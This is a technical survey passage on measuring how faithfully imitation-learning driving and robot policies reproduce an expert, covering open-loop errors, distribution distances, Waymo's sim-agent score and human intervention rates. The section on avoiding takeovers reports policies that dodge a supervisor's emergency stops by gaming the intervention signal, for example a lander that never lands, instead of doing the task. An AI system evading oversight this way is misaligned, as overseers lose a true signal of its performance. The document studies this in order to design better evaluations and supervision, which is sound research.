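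Their argument also depends on exact matches, which a learner can't achieve when actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed tasks in which a smooth, deterministic learner's errors when it runs exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This happens even though the effect of a small push on these systems dies out by itself. The demonstrations fit two different models of how the system responds, and actions that stabilize the system under one model can destabilize it under the other. As an example of exponential growth, an error that increases by 5% at each step is about 17,000 times larger after 200 steps.

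These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways to avoid them. Simple cloning works if the demonstrations are varied enough. Policies that remove noise in steps, or that commit to several actions at a time, can also avoid them. The result covers only learning from demonstrations, so it doesn't apply to a learner that can also train on takeovers.

Step-by-step policies may fail for reasons besides accumulated error. In experiments in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), policies that chose one action at a time almost always failed at tasks that policies committing to long sequences of actions could do. But a policy that chose one action at a time from randomly delayed observations also did well. An alternative explanation is that a human demonstrator's next action depends on what they were already doing, which a policy that sees only the present moment can't reproduce.

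### How well open-loop scores predict performance

Open-loop scores can be misleading in practice, not only in the worst cases. Codevilla and colleagues compared two driving models with similar prediction errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. A large but brief error barely changes an average over hours of driving.

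*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) reported an even wider gap. On one simulated task, the best policy succeeded 80.7% of the time and the policy with the lowest validation loss 2.7%. On another, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. Adding more validation data didn't help.

Cowling's study is one of the few to use a real robot on a large scale. He measured the open-loop error of 82 trained policies on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared it with their success in 930 attempts at the task. Within each kind of policy, the rank correlation between error and success ranged from −0.23 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that error predicted success perfectly. However, the number of demonstrations in the training set predicted success just as well, and among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict success.

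When Cowling compared different kinds of policy, those with higher error tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of +0.90 between error and success at 200 demonstrations. The kind with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. The reversal is partly an artefact, because Cowling scored each policy over the number of steps it executes before planning again, and errors grow with that number. But in most of that policy's failures, the arm never moved. For another policy that often failed to start, the correlation was −0.81 when Cowling counted only the attempts in which the arm moved. These results come from one task on one robot, tested in dimmer light than in the demonstrations.

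Huang and colleagues trace much of the problem to movements that don't affect success. A robot can carry a bottle high or low, and the difference from the expert's path adds a lot to the squared error, while the grasp, which needs precision, takes only a moment. They had an AI agent watch the test videos and mark the critical stretches, then measured error only there, with some adjustments for timing and smoothing. Across 27 policies in simulation, this strengthened the correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87. The ordinary squared error did worst among policies that differed in the amount of training data. Its correlation with success there was +0.90, meaning that more successful policies tended to have higher error.

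Results in driving are similar. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used published results for seven systems to compare their distance from the human's path with their scores in a driving simulator. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the seven pairs of numbers it lists give about −0.14. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance with so few systems. A different open-loop score, which checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with simulator performance among eight systems. But an especially cautious system came third by that score and fifth in the simulator, which penalises driving too slowly.

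The scores that best predict success do so partly because they leave out differences from the expert. A score based on collisions and progress hardly depends on how the human drove, and a score based on critical moments leaves out the route the bottle takes across the table. Compared with other scores, these are better evidence that a policy meets the expert's goal but weaker evidence that it behaves as the expert does.

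### When an open-loop score is still useful

Log-likelihood on held-out runs directly measures how closely a policy reproduces the expert's pattern of behaviour in the expert's own situations. If that is all the score is used to claim, a weak correlation with success doesn't count against it. The claim doesn't cover what the policy will do once it is in control.

Open-loop scores are also useful during training. Cowling recommends using the error in the policy's actions to decide when to stop training and to spot broken runs, which stand out from the rest. For policies that remove noise in steps, the loss on held-out demonstrations is a bad guide to when to stop. If he had stopped each such run he tracked when that loss was lowest, every one would have ended after a tenth of the planned training.

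It is less clear whether an open-loop score can pick the best version from a single training run. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, squared error ranked five versions from different stages of training in the correct order. The 2021 results suggest the opposite, and Cowling tried only the final versions on the robot. The results may differ partly because one study used validation loss and another used action error.

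Engineers who work with one kind of policy can calibrate a score by running some of their policies for real. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) measured how strongly a policy's actions respond to an error in its position readings. Across 16 policies of one kind on one task, this open-loop measure had a rank correlation of 0.93 with success. Surprisingly, the policies that seemed least disturbed by the errors succeeded least often, so without the real runs an engineer would probably have chosen the worst policy.

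The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends supporting any claim about a driving system with at least one score from real logs and one closed-loop test in which other road users react. In the parked-vehicle case, a single closed-loop run would be enough to rule out learner A.

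## Comparing whole runs with the expert's own

Telling learner C from learner D takes more than one run, because both get past the parked vehicle every time. The engineers have each policy perform the task alone many times, and the expert performs it alone from the same starting positions. For every run, they compute features such as which side the car passes on, its speed or its distance from the kerb, and then compare each policy's values with the expert's.

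Comparing whole runs is a closed-loop test, so the policy's own mistakes affect the result. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) ran eight models of human highway driving in a simulator. The models fitted to data crashed and left the road much more often than the rule-based ones. Judged by eye, three of the rule-based models looked most like recorded human driving. Another observer might disagree with that judgement, and a numerical measure is easier to check.

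### Matching averages

One option is to compare averages. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state s by a list of features φ(s), each between 0 and 1. A policy's feature expectations are the totals it collects on average, with later steps counting for less:

μ(π) = mean over runs of π of [φ(s_0) + γ · φ(s_1) + γ² · φ(s_2) + ...]

Suppose that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. Then

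|V_R(π) − V_R(π_E)| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖

where the double bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. A policy that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore does about as well as the expert on the expert's own goal, even if nobody knows the weights. The engineers no longer have to infer the goal from behaviour, but they do have to list every feature the expert cares about. If they leave something out, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much it matters.

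To test this, one of the two researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, the driver and the learned policy each spent 60% of the time in the right lane. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the policy 32%. Abbeel and Ng judged that the policy had picked up the style in every case. They may be right, but two minutes of driving per style is too little to tell whether a gap of 15 percentage points is large for this driver.

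Averages also hide how behaviour varies. Learner A always steers at the expert's average, so it matches the expert perfectly on that feature, but it hits the parked vehicle. Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by using a separate yes-or-no feature for each lane, so that the averages give the share of time spent in each.

Even so, quite different policies can have the same feature expectations. One version of Abbeel and Ng's method picks one of several policies at random at the start of each run. If one policy always keeps left and another always keeps right, the mixture can match the feature expectations of a driver who changes lanes halfway, although no single run resembles that driver's.

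### Comparing distributions

Engineers can instead compare how often each outcome occurs. Let p(x) be the share of the expert's runs with outcome x, and q(x) the share of the learner's. The usual measures are:

- **Total variation:** ½ · sum over x of |p(x) − q(x)|. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. It takes no account of how far apart two outcomes are.
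- **Kullback–Leibler divergence:** sum over x of q(x) · log(q(x) / p(x)), which Ling and colleagues use as a training objective. It is infinite if the learner does anything the expert never did, and swapping p and q changes the result.
- **Jensen–Shannon divergence:** the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of p and q from their midpoint, (p + q)/2. It is always finite and treats p and q alike. With logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1.
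- **Bhattacharyya distance:** −log(sum over x of √(p(x) · q(x))). The sum measures overlap and is 1 when the distributions match. The distance is infinite when they don't overlap at all.
- **Wasserstein distance:** the smallest average distance by which the learner's outcomes would have to move to match the expert's. It distinguishes near misses from large differences, but it requires a sensible distance between outcomes.

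For the parked vehicle, we can sort the runs into left, right and other, and the expert's shares are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A's and B's runs are always "other". The Wasserstein distance in the table uses the steering values instead of these three classes.

| Measure | A (hits the vehicle) | B (stops) | C (always left) | D (left 70%, right 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average steering | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
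| Total variation | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler | ∞ | ∞ | 0.36 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon (base 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Bhattacharyya | ∞ | ∞ | 0.18 | 0 |
| Wasserstein, on steering | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 |

Only the two measures based on steering values give A and B different scores, and both rank the car that crashes above the one that stops. Swapping the arguments of the Kullback–Leibler divergence makes C's value infinite, because the expert sometimes goes right and C never does.

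For A, B and C, the Wasserstein distance equals the mean absolute error from the open-loop test. For D, the error was 0.84 but the distance is 0. The open-loop test penalised D for going left on an approach where the driver had gone right, whereas the Wasserstein distance compares only the two sets of runs as a whole.

### The choice of features fixes the target

If the engineers merge left and right into a single class, "passed", C and D both have a total variation distance of 0 from the expert. If they keep the classes separate, D is closer. Suppose the driver went right exactly when a cyclist was on the left, and the engineers record whether the cyclist was there as well as the side taken. Neither learner responds to the cyclist, so each one's distance becomes the share of approaches on which it takes the opposite side from the driver, as calculated earlier.

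| Features compared | C's total variation | D's total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Passed or not | 0 | 0 |
| Left, right or other | 0.30 | 0 |
| Side, together with presence of a cyclist | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Every row uses the same runs and formula, but the first result is a tie, the second a win for D and the third a win for C. Whoever chooses the features therefore decides whether the policy should be faithful to the goal of passing, to the driver's overall habits or to the driver's response to cyclists. It is best to choose them before seeing any results, because engineers who choose afterwards may pick the features on which their policy happens to do well.

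### Similarity to the expert in two intervention studies

In the real-car test of HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues compared the distribution of each policy's steering angles with the distribution in human driving data. The Bhattacharyya distance was 0.1173 for cloning, 0.1057 for DAgger and 0.0834 for HG-DAgger, which they describe as 21.1% closer to the human than DAgger. The difference looks smaller when the usual formula is used to convert these distances to overlaps of about 0.89, 0.90 and 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Steering angles are also a narrow measure, because two drivers can use the same angles equally often but at different places on the road.

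Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEReQ*, used several features. Their method starts from a policy that can already do the task and uses interventions to learn how the expert's preferences differ from that policy's. In one simulated task, a robot arm pushed a wine bottle to a goal. The original policy pushed anywhere along the bottle's height, while the expert preferred to push near the bottom. After training, Chen and colleagues let each policy run alone for 100 trials, did the same with the expert, and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each feature:

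| Feature | MEReQ | HG-DAgger (adapted) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the arm's tip to the bottle | 0.237 | 0.240 |
| Distance from the bottle to the goal | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| Acceleration of the arm's tip | 0.460 | 0.707 |
| Distance from the table | 0.177 | 0.284 |

Both policies had reached the point where the expert took over on no more than 10% of steps. They were nearly equal in how they approached the bottle, but HG-DAgger's accelerations were much less like the expert's, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden.

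The expert in this test was a program trained on a known reward. When people supervised the robot, Chen and colleagues measured only how much intervention each method needed, so the study provides no evidence about how closely the trained policies resembled a human.

### Scoring policies against recorded traffic

The best-known likeness score for driving comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which the self-driving company Waymo launched in 2023 to compare simulated road users. A car that never moves can avoid most collisions, so, as Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, point out, a low collision rate doesn't show that the traffic is realistic. Their score works as follows:

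1. A program receives about one second of a recorded traffic scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times.
2. For each road user and each feature, the evaluator sorts the simulated values into a histogram.
3. The evaluator looks up the probability that the histogram gives to each value in the real recording, and averages these over the run.
4. The final score is a weighted average over all the features and scenes, with higher scores for closer matches.

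The original nine features covered speed and turning, distances and collisions between road users, and position on the road. Waymo's *Sim Agents* lists running a red light as a tenth feature for 2025. The organisers set the weights by hand and revise the details each year, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

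In 2023, an exact replay of the recording scored only 0.722, because the histogram combines all the moments of a run. A car that spends half its time at 5 metres per second and half at 10 gets a speed score of 0.5 even when the simulation copies it perfectly. The best competition entry scored 0.645, which might look poor without the replay score and two others for comparison. Cars that continued at constant velocity scored 0.287, and random movement scored 0.155.

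The score also doesn't depend on when events happen. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse added false collisions to copies of the human recordings. Adding one collision to each of the 32 runs lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every moment of a single run hardly changed it. Collisions and leaving the road made up half the total weight in the version she examined.

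She then scored a hypothetical policy that drives exactly like the recorded humans but never collides or leaves the road. It received 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. This was a later version of the score, so the similarity to the replay's 0.722 is a coincidence. The policy lost points because 4.2% of the recorded paths in her sample contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. She attributes nearly all of the collisions to labelling errors. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a similar case, in which noise made the recorded human car appear to hit the edge of the road and a policy that avoided the edge scored lower. Its manual review found such problems in about 6% of scenes.

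A policy meant to drive as people really do should reproduce their real collisions, but not collisions that appear only because of errors in the data. This distinction matters more when developers train on the score, as in *RLFTSim* (2026), because a policy can then raise its score by learning those errors.

Policies that succeed equally often can still differ in how closely they resemble human behavior. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by having copies of the same policy drive among one another, with a reward only for reaching the destination safely. Some versions also had to stay close to a model of human driving, fitted to as little as ten minutes of data. In tests among recorded human traffic, policies trained without human data completed 96.7% of their drives without a collision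 or leaving the road, and those trained with 30 minutes of it completed 96.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the policies trained with human data behaved more like the recorded drivers on Waymo's measure. The at-fault collision rate was also lower, at 0.7% with 30 minutes of human data compared with 2.1% with none.

In all this work, "the human" is a mixture of many road users, so a high score is evidence that a policy fits in with the recorded traffic but little evidence that it is faithful to any one driver. Combining scenes can hide further differences. For example, a policy that drives too fast in towns and too slowly on main roads may have the right speeds overall. Montali and colleagues found that distances computed over a whole dataset were not very sensitive.

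### How far the expert is from themselves

People don't perform a task exactly the same way twice. Even professional racing drivers vary from lap to lap and adapt to changes in the car, so *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares its policy with a range of expert runs instead of a single ideal lap. The distance between policy and expert therefore needs to be compared with the distance between two sets of runs by the same expert.

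Suppose the driver goes left at the parked vehicle with probability 0.7 on every approach. Two sets of 100 passes by this driver will differ by about 0.05 in total variation on average, just by chance. With only ten passes in each set, the average difference is about 0.16. D behaves identically to the driver, so we should expect the same differences when comparing its passes with the driver's. A measured distance of 0.05 from 100 passes each would therefore be no evidence that D differs from the driver.

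The number of classes also affects the total variation. If the engineers sort 100 runs by each of two identical drivers into 20 equally likely speed ranges, the total variation will be about 0.25 from chance alone. So the baseline is only useful if it uses the same number of runs, the same features and the same classes as the main comparison. More runs reduce the chance variation, and confidence intervals show how much remains.

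The distance between two experts is also useful. If a colleague of the driver goes left half the time, the colleague's long-run distance from the driver is 0.20. C's is 0.30, so C resembles this driver less than the colleague does. A policy about as far from the driver as the colleague is may have learned how people generally do the task, but there is little reason to call it faithful to this driver in particular.

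Published distances often lack such a scale. In the HG-DAgger test, if two sets of the human's own steering data were 0.08 apart, the final policy would be about as close to the human as could be expected, but if they were 0.01 apart, all three policies would be far off. *HAD-Gen* (2025) reports a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.3530 between the speeds of simulated and real cars and concludes that its simulated driving is human-like, but that number alone isn't enough to judge the claim. Comparing it with figures from another paper wouldn't help unless both papers used the same classes and logarithm base.

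Waymo's replay score compares a recording with an exact copy of itself. It doesn't show how closely the same people would match that recording if the scene happened again, because Waymo has only one recorded continuation of each scene.

The expert should provide the baseline by repeating the task on different days, because runs from one session reflect the same mood and level of practice. The engineers should then compare whole sessions with each other. If they shuffle individual moments into two groups, neighbouring moments will end up in both groups and the expert will look more consistent than they are.

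### Why takeovers can't serve as the reference

An intervention log already contains human driving, so it is tempting to use that as the expert's side of the comparison. But takeovers overrepresent trouble. In the earlier example, the car was close to a crash for 80% of the takeover data but for only 2% of the same person's complete drives. Suppose a new policy spends 10% of its time close to a crash:

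| Compared with | Policy's total variation | Total variation of the expert's complete drives |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Other complete drives by the expert | 0.08 | about 0 |

If takeovers are the reference, the policy appears more like the expert than the expert's own normal driving does, and making the policy safer would increase its distance from them.

The demonstrations that HG-DAgger starts with can't serve as the reference either, because the policy has trained on them. The engineers need separate, uninterrupted runs by the expert, with the same controls and starting positions as the policy's test, and must keep them out of training. These runs contain few recoveries. If the claim of faithfulness covers recoveries too, the engineers can start both the policy and the expert from the same awkward positions, such as close to the edge of the lane, and compare those runs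 separately.

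## Using the supervisor's interventions and judgements as a measure

Collecting uninterrupted expert runs takes extra time, but a system that learns from interventions already has someone watching it. If that person takes over less from one round to the next, engineers usually conclude that the policy is improving. *UniIntervene* (2026) has two main results, the success rate and the human intervention rate, and reports 57% fewer interventions than HIL-SERL. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) used HG-DAgger to train robots on eight tasks, such as hanging up a mug and preparing breakfast bowls. Over four rounds, the share of time under human control fell by 69.5% on average. The policies' average success rate without help rose from 25.6% before the corrections to 93.9% after them.

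A falling intervention rate is evidence of growing faithfulness only if the supervisor takes over when, and only when, the policy departs from the target. The supervisor also has to be as strict in the last round as in the first, and the situations have to stay equally hard, because an easier route also leads to fewer takeovers.

### Four ways to count

The rate per step is the share of time under human control. For N runs of T steps each, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines it as

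(1/N) · sum over runs of (1/T) · sum over t of 1[an intervention is active at step t]

When runs differ in length, the average share of steps a person controls depends on whether each run or each step counts equally. If a person controls 5 steps of a 10-step run and none of a 90-step run, the average of the two runs' shares is 25%, but the person controls only 5% of all steps. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) counts each step equally and averages over the latest five runs, because the shares for single runs fluctuate a lot.

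The rate per run is the share of runs with at least one takeover, and it depends heavily on run length. If a takeover starts with probability 0.001 at every step, about 18% of 200-step runs will contain at least one, compared with 86% of 2,000-step runs.

The time to first takeover is how long the policy acts before the human first steps in. The policy alone produces every step up to that point, while later steps benefit from the human having put the robot back in a good position. A run without a takeover has no such time, and leaving those runs out makes a good policy look bad. If nine runs out of ten finish without a takeover and the tenth has one at step 20, the average without those nine runs is 20 steps. It is better to report the share of runs still free of takeovers after 50 steps, 100 steps and so on.

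Total human effort also includes the time spent watching, resetting the robot and labelling the data. In the study by Ai and colleagues, takeover time per run fell by 72%, but the operators still supervised every run, and the researchers did not measure their total time. If a task lasts 83 seconds and the operator's time in control falls from 20 seconds to 6, someone still has to supervise for all 83 seconds. Total effort matters for judging how practical the method is, but it is a poor measure of faithfulness.

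These averages can hide where the remaining takeovers occur. When the robot packed books into a basket, operators had by the fourth round largely stopped correcting how it picked up the books, but they still often took over when it had to lift the basket with both hands. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* also recommends reporting the rule that triggers interventions and how its designers calibrated it. For a human supervisor, the equivalent is reporting what the person was asked to object to.

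### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, examine what a policy can learn if its only aim is to avoid takeovers. They study emergency stops, in which the supervisor ends the run without demonstrating anything. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor steps in when the policy takes action a in state s. The policy's intervention rate is then

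I(d_π) = mean over (s, a) ~ d_π of φ(s, a)

The occupancies of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, usually in far more than three dimensions. It has no dents or holes because any blend of two occupancies is also the occupancy of some policy. The intervention rate is a linear function on this solid, because doubling the time spent on a state-action pair doubles that pair's contribution to the rate. A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value on a face, which may be a single corner, an edge, a flat side or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Pronovost and colleagues call the face with the lowest intervention rate the minimal-intervention face. All policies on it have the same intervention rate, so the rate can't be used to distinguish them.

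The parked-vehicle example has one situation with four possible outcomes: hitting the vehicle, stopping, passing on the left and passing on the right. A policy gives each outcome a share, and the four shares add up to 1, so the polytope is a tetrahedron with one outcome at each corner.

A supervisor who intervenes only when a collision is imminent does so every time with learner A and never with the others. The minimal-intervention face is then the triangle between stopping, left and right, which contains B, C and D. Another supervisor might also intervene when progress stalls, as the participants studied by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to. This supervisor intervenes with both A and B, so the face shrinks to the edge between left and right. C is at one end of that edge and D is 30% of the way along it, so neither supervisor's interventions distinguish C from D.

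A stricter supervisor might do so. Suppose again that the driver went right exactly when a cyclist was on the left, and that the supervisor sees the cyclist and stops any pass on the side the driver wouldn't have taken. The expected takeovers per 100 approaches are:

| The supervisor acts on | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent collision | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision or stalled progress | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
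| Collision, stalled progress or the wrong side | 100 | 100 | 30 | 42 |

In general, if the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the supervisor stops every other action, the face is a single point, the expert's occupancy. But if the supervisor prevents only one rare disaster, the face contains the occupancies of a huge range of policies.

If an expert really does choose at random, a low intervention rate can't establish that a policy reproduces that variety, however strict the supervisor is. Every face includes at least one corner, and a corner is a policy that always makes the same choice in a given state. D is in the middle of an edge, so a supervisor who judges each action by itself and has no objection to D has no objection to C either.

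Pronovost and colleagues measure the informativeness of a supervisor by how much the policies on the face can differ in the true reward R:

largest value of [mean over (s, a) ~ d of R(s, a) − mean over (s, a) ~ d' of R(s, a)], for d and d' on the face

A smaller gap means a more informative supervisor. If the gap is at most ε, every policy on the face scores within ε of the best one there. With a reward of 1 for passing the parked vehicle and 0 otherwise, the gap is 1 for the supervisor who acts only on collisions, because both B and C avoid takeovers. The gap is 0 for the supervisor who also acts when progress stalls. The gap measures only how informative the supervisor is about the goal, so even when it is 0, it may be impossible to infer from takeovers which side the driver prefers.

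The clearest demonstration uses Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small spacecraft has to land on a pad. The simulated supervisor stopped the craft if it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained with RLIF, which penalises only interventions, learned to avoid them by staying away from the ground, so it never landed on the pad. In a simulated running task with a different supervisor, the RLIF policy bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

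In other tests, the supervisor intervened when the policy's action was worse than the best action by more than a threshold B. For Lunar Lander, the researchers set B to 1, 3 or 5, where a higher value meant a more lenient supervisor. RLIF did well with strict supervisors and worse with lenient ones. Its success rate also fell when the supervisor intervened late, from 62% with no delay to between 27% and 46% with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and 1% with a delay of 32 steps. The results varied so much between training runs that the order among the shorter delays is unreliable, but the drop at 32 steps is clear.

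A policy can learn to avoid takeovers even when they carry no penalty. When the training program treated an emergency stop as the end of the task, the policy lost any reward it could have earned afterwards. In a test with the intervention penalty set to zero, it still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues therefore end the run at the stop but have the program estimate the reward that would have followed.

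### Staying close to an earlier policy

Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), adds a second source of information. It starts from a prior policy π_0, such as one cloned from demonstrations, and looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

sum over t of γ^t · [−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω · D_KL(π(s_t) || π_0(s_t))]

The first term penalises takeovers and the second penalises departures from the prior. When ω is very small, avoiding takeovers takes priority, and the prior term only affects the choice among policies that avoid them. The version of RLIF that the researchers analyse has a slight preference for randomness instead, which is equivalent to using a prior that gives every action equal probability.

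Suppose that cloning has produced a policy that passes the parked vehicle on the left 56% of the time and on the right 24%, stops 10% of the time and hits the vehicle 10%. If the supervisor acts only on collisions, RIFT removes the collisions and keeps the other choices in proportion, at about 62% left, 27% right and 11% stopping. RLIF chooses each of the three equally often. If the supervisor also acts on stalled progress, RIFT passes on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%, as the driver does, while RLIF passes on each side half the time. RIFT resembles the driver here because the cloned policy already had the right balance between left and right, and the takeovers did not contribute to it.

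In the delay tests, RIFT succeeded at least 99% of the time, even with a delay of 64 steps. When the simulated supervisor failed to react on 98% of the steps that called for a stop, RIFT succeeded in 98% of runs, compared with 34% for RLIF. False alarms lowered RIFT's success rate more because they cut runs short. When almost every good run would have contained a false alarm, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

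All the supervisors in these tests were programs. Most of the priors were clones of the optimal policy that served as the expert, so they contained a good deal of information about the task. To test a prior without that information, the researchers trained one only to avoid takeovers. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed its success rate. They also prove that whenever the face contains more than one occupancy, any rule for picking one will be wrong for some possible goal.

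In one experiment, the researchers made the supervisor object to descents that the expert would have made. RIFT's policy still landed, but it approached more slowly than the expert or the prior and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. This result matters for faithfulness because the policy avoided takeovers and completed the task in a way that neither the expert nor the prior had shown.

When, then, does avoiding takeovers bring a policy closer to the expert? Pronovost and colleagues derive a condition for small changes to the policy, which we can write as

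I(d_π) > I(d_E)

Avoiding takeovers makes the policy more like the expert, at least approximately, as long as the supervisor would interrupt the policy more often than they would interrupt the expert. Once the policy's interruption rate is below the expert's, a further fall no longer shows that the policy is becoming more like the expert. Engineers can estimate the expert's rate by mixing some of the expert's runs into the supervisor's session without saying which they are. If the supervisor tries to interrupt 5% of the expert's runs, a policy with a rate of 1% isn't more faithful than one with a rate of 5%.

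### When the supervisor changes

The geometric analysis holds φ fixed, but a person's standard can shift over months of supervision. Someone who has watched hundreds of good runs may trust the policy and look away, or get used to behaviour they once corrected. The intervention rate then falls even though the policy hasn't changed. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, the effort c of taking over can be mental as well as physical, according to USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California. If c rises from 2 to 3 in the glass-jar example, the chance of a takeover falls from 84% to 50%.

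Changing the supervisor can have a similar effect. Ai and colleagues had three operators with different levels of experience each supervise the mug-hanging task. In the first round, they were in control for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. The operator with the highest share may have been stricter or needed longer for each correction. If one operator had supervised the early rounds and another the late ones, this share could have halved for that reason alone.

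Engineers can test the supervisor's alertness by planting errors. In simulation, or at a safe speed, the software occasionally replaces the policy's action with a known mistake, and the engineers record how often the supervisor reacts. Suppose the supervisor catches 18 of 20 planted errors in the first month and intervenes 30 times for other reasons. In the third month, they catch 12 of 20 and intervene 20 times for other reasons. Dividing these other interventions by the catch rates gives an estimate of the policy's errors in each month, 30 / 0.9 ≈ 33 and 20 / 0.6 ≈ 33. The policy's apparent improvement may therefore be due entirely to the supervisor being less alert. The correction is rough, because catching 12 of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 36% to 81%. It also assumes that the planted errors are about as easy to spot as the policy's own.

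Planted errors test attention better than tolerance, because a supervisor who catches every serious mistake may still have become more tolerant of small ones. To test tolerance, the engineers can keep the first round's policy and include some of its runs, unannounced, in later sessions. If the supervisor interrupts the old policy less often than before under the same conditions, their standard has become more lenient.

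Written criteria make such shifts less likely, but they have to fit the purpose. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, wrote a procedure to make their comparison of training methods fair. The operator completes the first three to five runs for the robot. After that, if the robot strays badly, the operator leaves it alone until time runs out. If it strays badly twice in the same place, the operator steps in earlier on the next run. After five failures in a row, the operator performs the whole task. Zhao and colleagues had one person supervise all the training in that comparison, and they concede that nobody can follow the procedure strictly.

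These rules suit training, because the robot has to explore, but they would be a poor measure of acceptability, because the operator deliberately lets the robot fail. Criteria for measuring acceptability should describe unacceptable behaviour, such as coming within 30 centimetres of the parked vehicle or standing still for five seconds. A program can then search the log for moments when the robot met these criteria and the operator did not take over.

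A second supervisor can help with standards that are harder to write down. This person watches recordings from early and late rounds in random order and marks where they would have taken over. The clips should stop before any real takeover and vary in length, so that the ending doesn't reveal whether one followed. If the second supervisor marks as many takeovers in late runs as in early ones, but the original supervisor's takeovers have halved, the original supervisor has probably become more lenient. The comparison between early and late runs is more reliable than the number of marks, because people may react differently when they aren't in the car.

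### Blind comparisons with the expert

People can also judge a policy without supervising it. In a blind comparison, a judge watches one run by the expert and one by the policy, from the same starting position and in random order, without knowing which is which. The recordings have to look alike except for the behaviour being judged. If the policy's runs come from a simulator and the expert's from a dashboard camera, the judge will be comparing the images instead of the driving.

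The meaning of the result depends on the question asked. "Which one is the expert?" tests whether the policy behaves like the expert. "Which would you rather ride in?" tests preference, and the policy can win by driving better than the expert. "Would you have taken over in either?" tests whether the policy meets the standard of acceptability, with the expert's run as a baseline.

A judge who can't tell the difference will answer the question about identity correctly half the time. With 100 pairs, 55 correct answers are consistent with guessing, but also with a true rate of about 65%. A small study that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence of similarity. Engineers should decide in advance the highest rate they would accept and collect enough pairs to rule out anything higher.

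The judge needs to see sets of runs to recognise learner C. If the driver chooses at random and goes left 70% of the time, only about 3% of the driver's sets of ten passes will be all on the left, compared with all of C's. D's sets will look like the driver's unless the judge can see why the driver chose each side, for instance from a recording that shows the cyclist.

Someone unfamiliar with the driver can judge whether a policy's driving looks human, but not whether it looks like that driver's. To test the resemblance to the driver, the engineers can first show the judge several runs by the driver and several by a colleague, then show the policy's runs and ask which person's driving they resemble. The driver may be a poor judge because they may recognise their own runs from memory.

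### Satisfaction ratings

Engineers can also ask users how satisfied they are with the system. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, did this with 43 participants in a moving driving simulator. The system controlled only the car's speed, and drivers could override it with the pedals or change its target speed.

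System A always went back to its original speeds, while System B learned from each drive. System B assumed that drivers react late, so it applied a pedal correction slightly earlier on the road than the driver had made it. It also assumed that they overreact, so it moved only halfway from its previous speed to the driver's and then smoothed the result. It adopted changes to the target speed directly.

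Each participant drove a 4.5-kilometre country road three times with System A, intervening as they liked on the first two drives and not at all on the third. They then filled in two questionnaires and repeated the procedure with System B, which had already learned from their second drive with A. The participants knew that the systems adapted in some way, but not how A and B differed.

| Average over all participants | System A | System B |
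|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction (1 to 5, higher is better) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Driving time with any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Driving time with a pedal intervention | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Driving time with a changed target speed | 39.76% | 12.42% |

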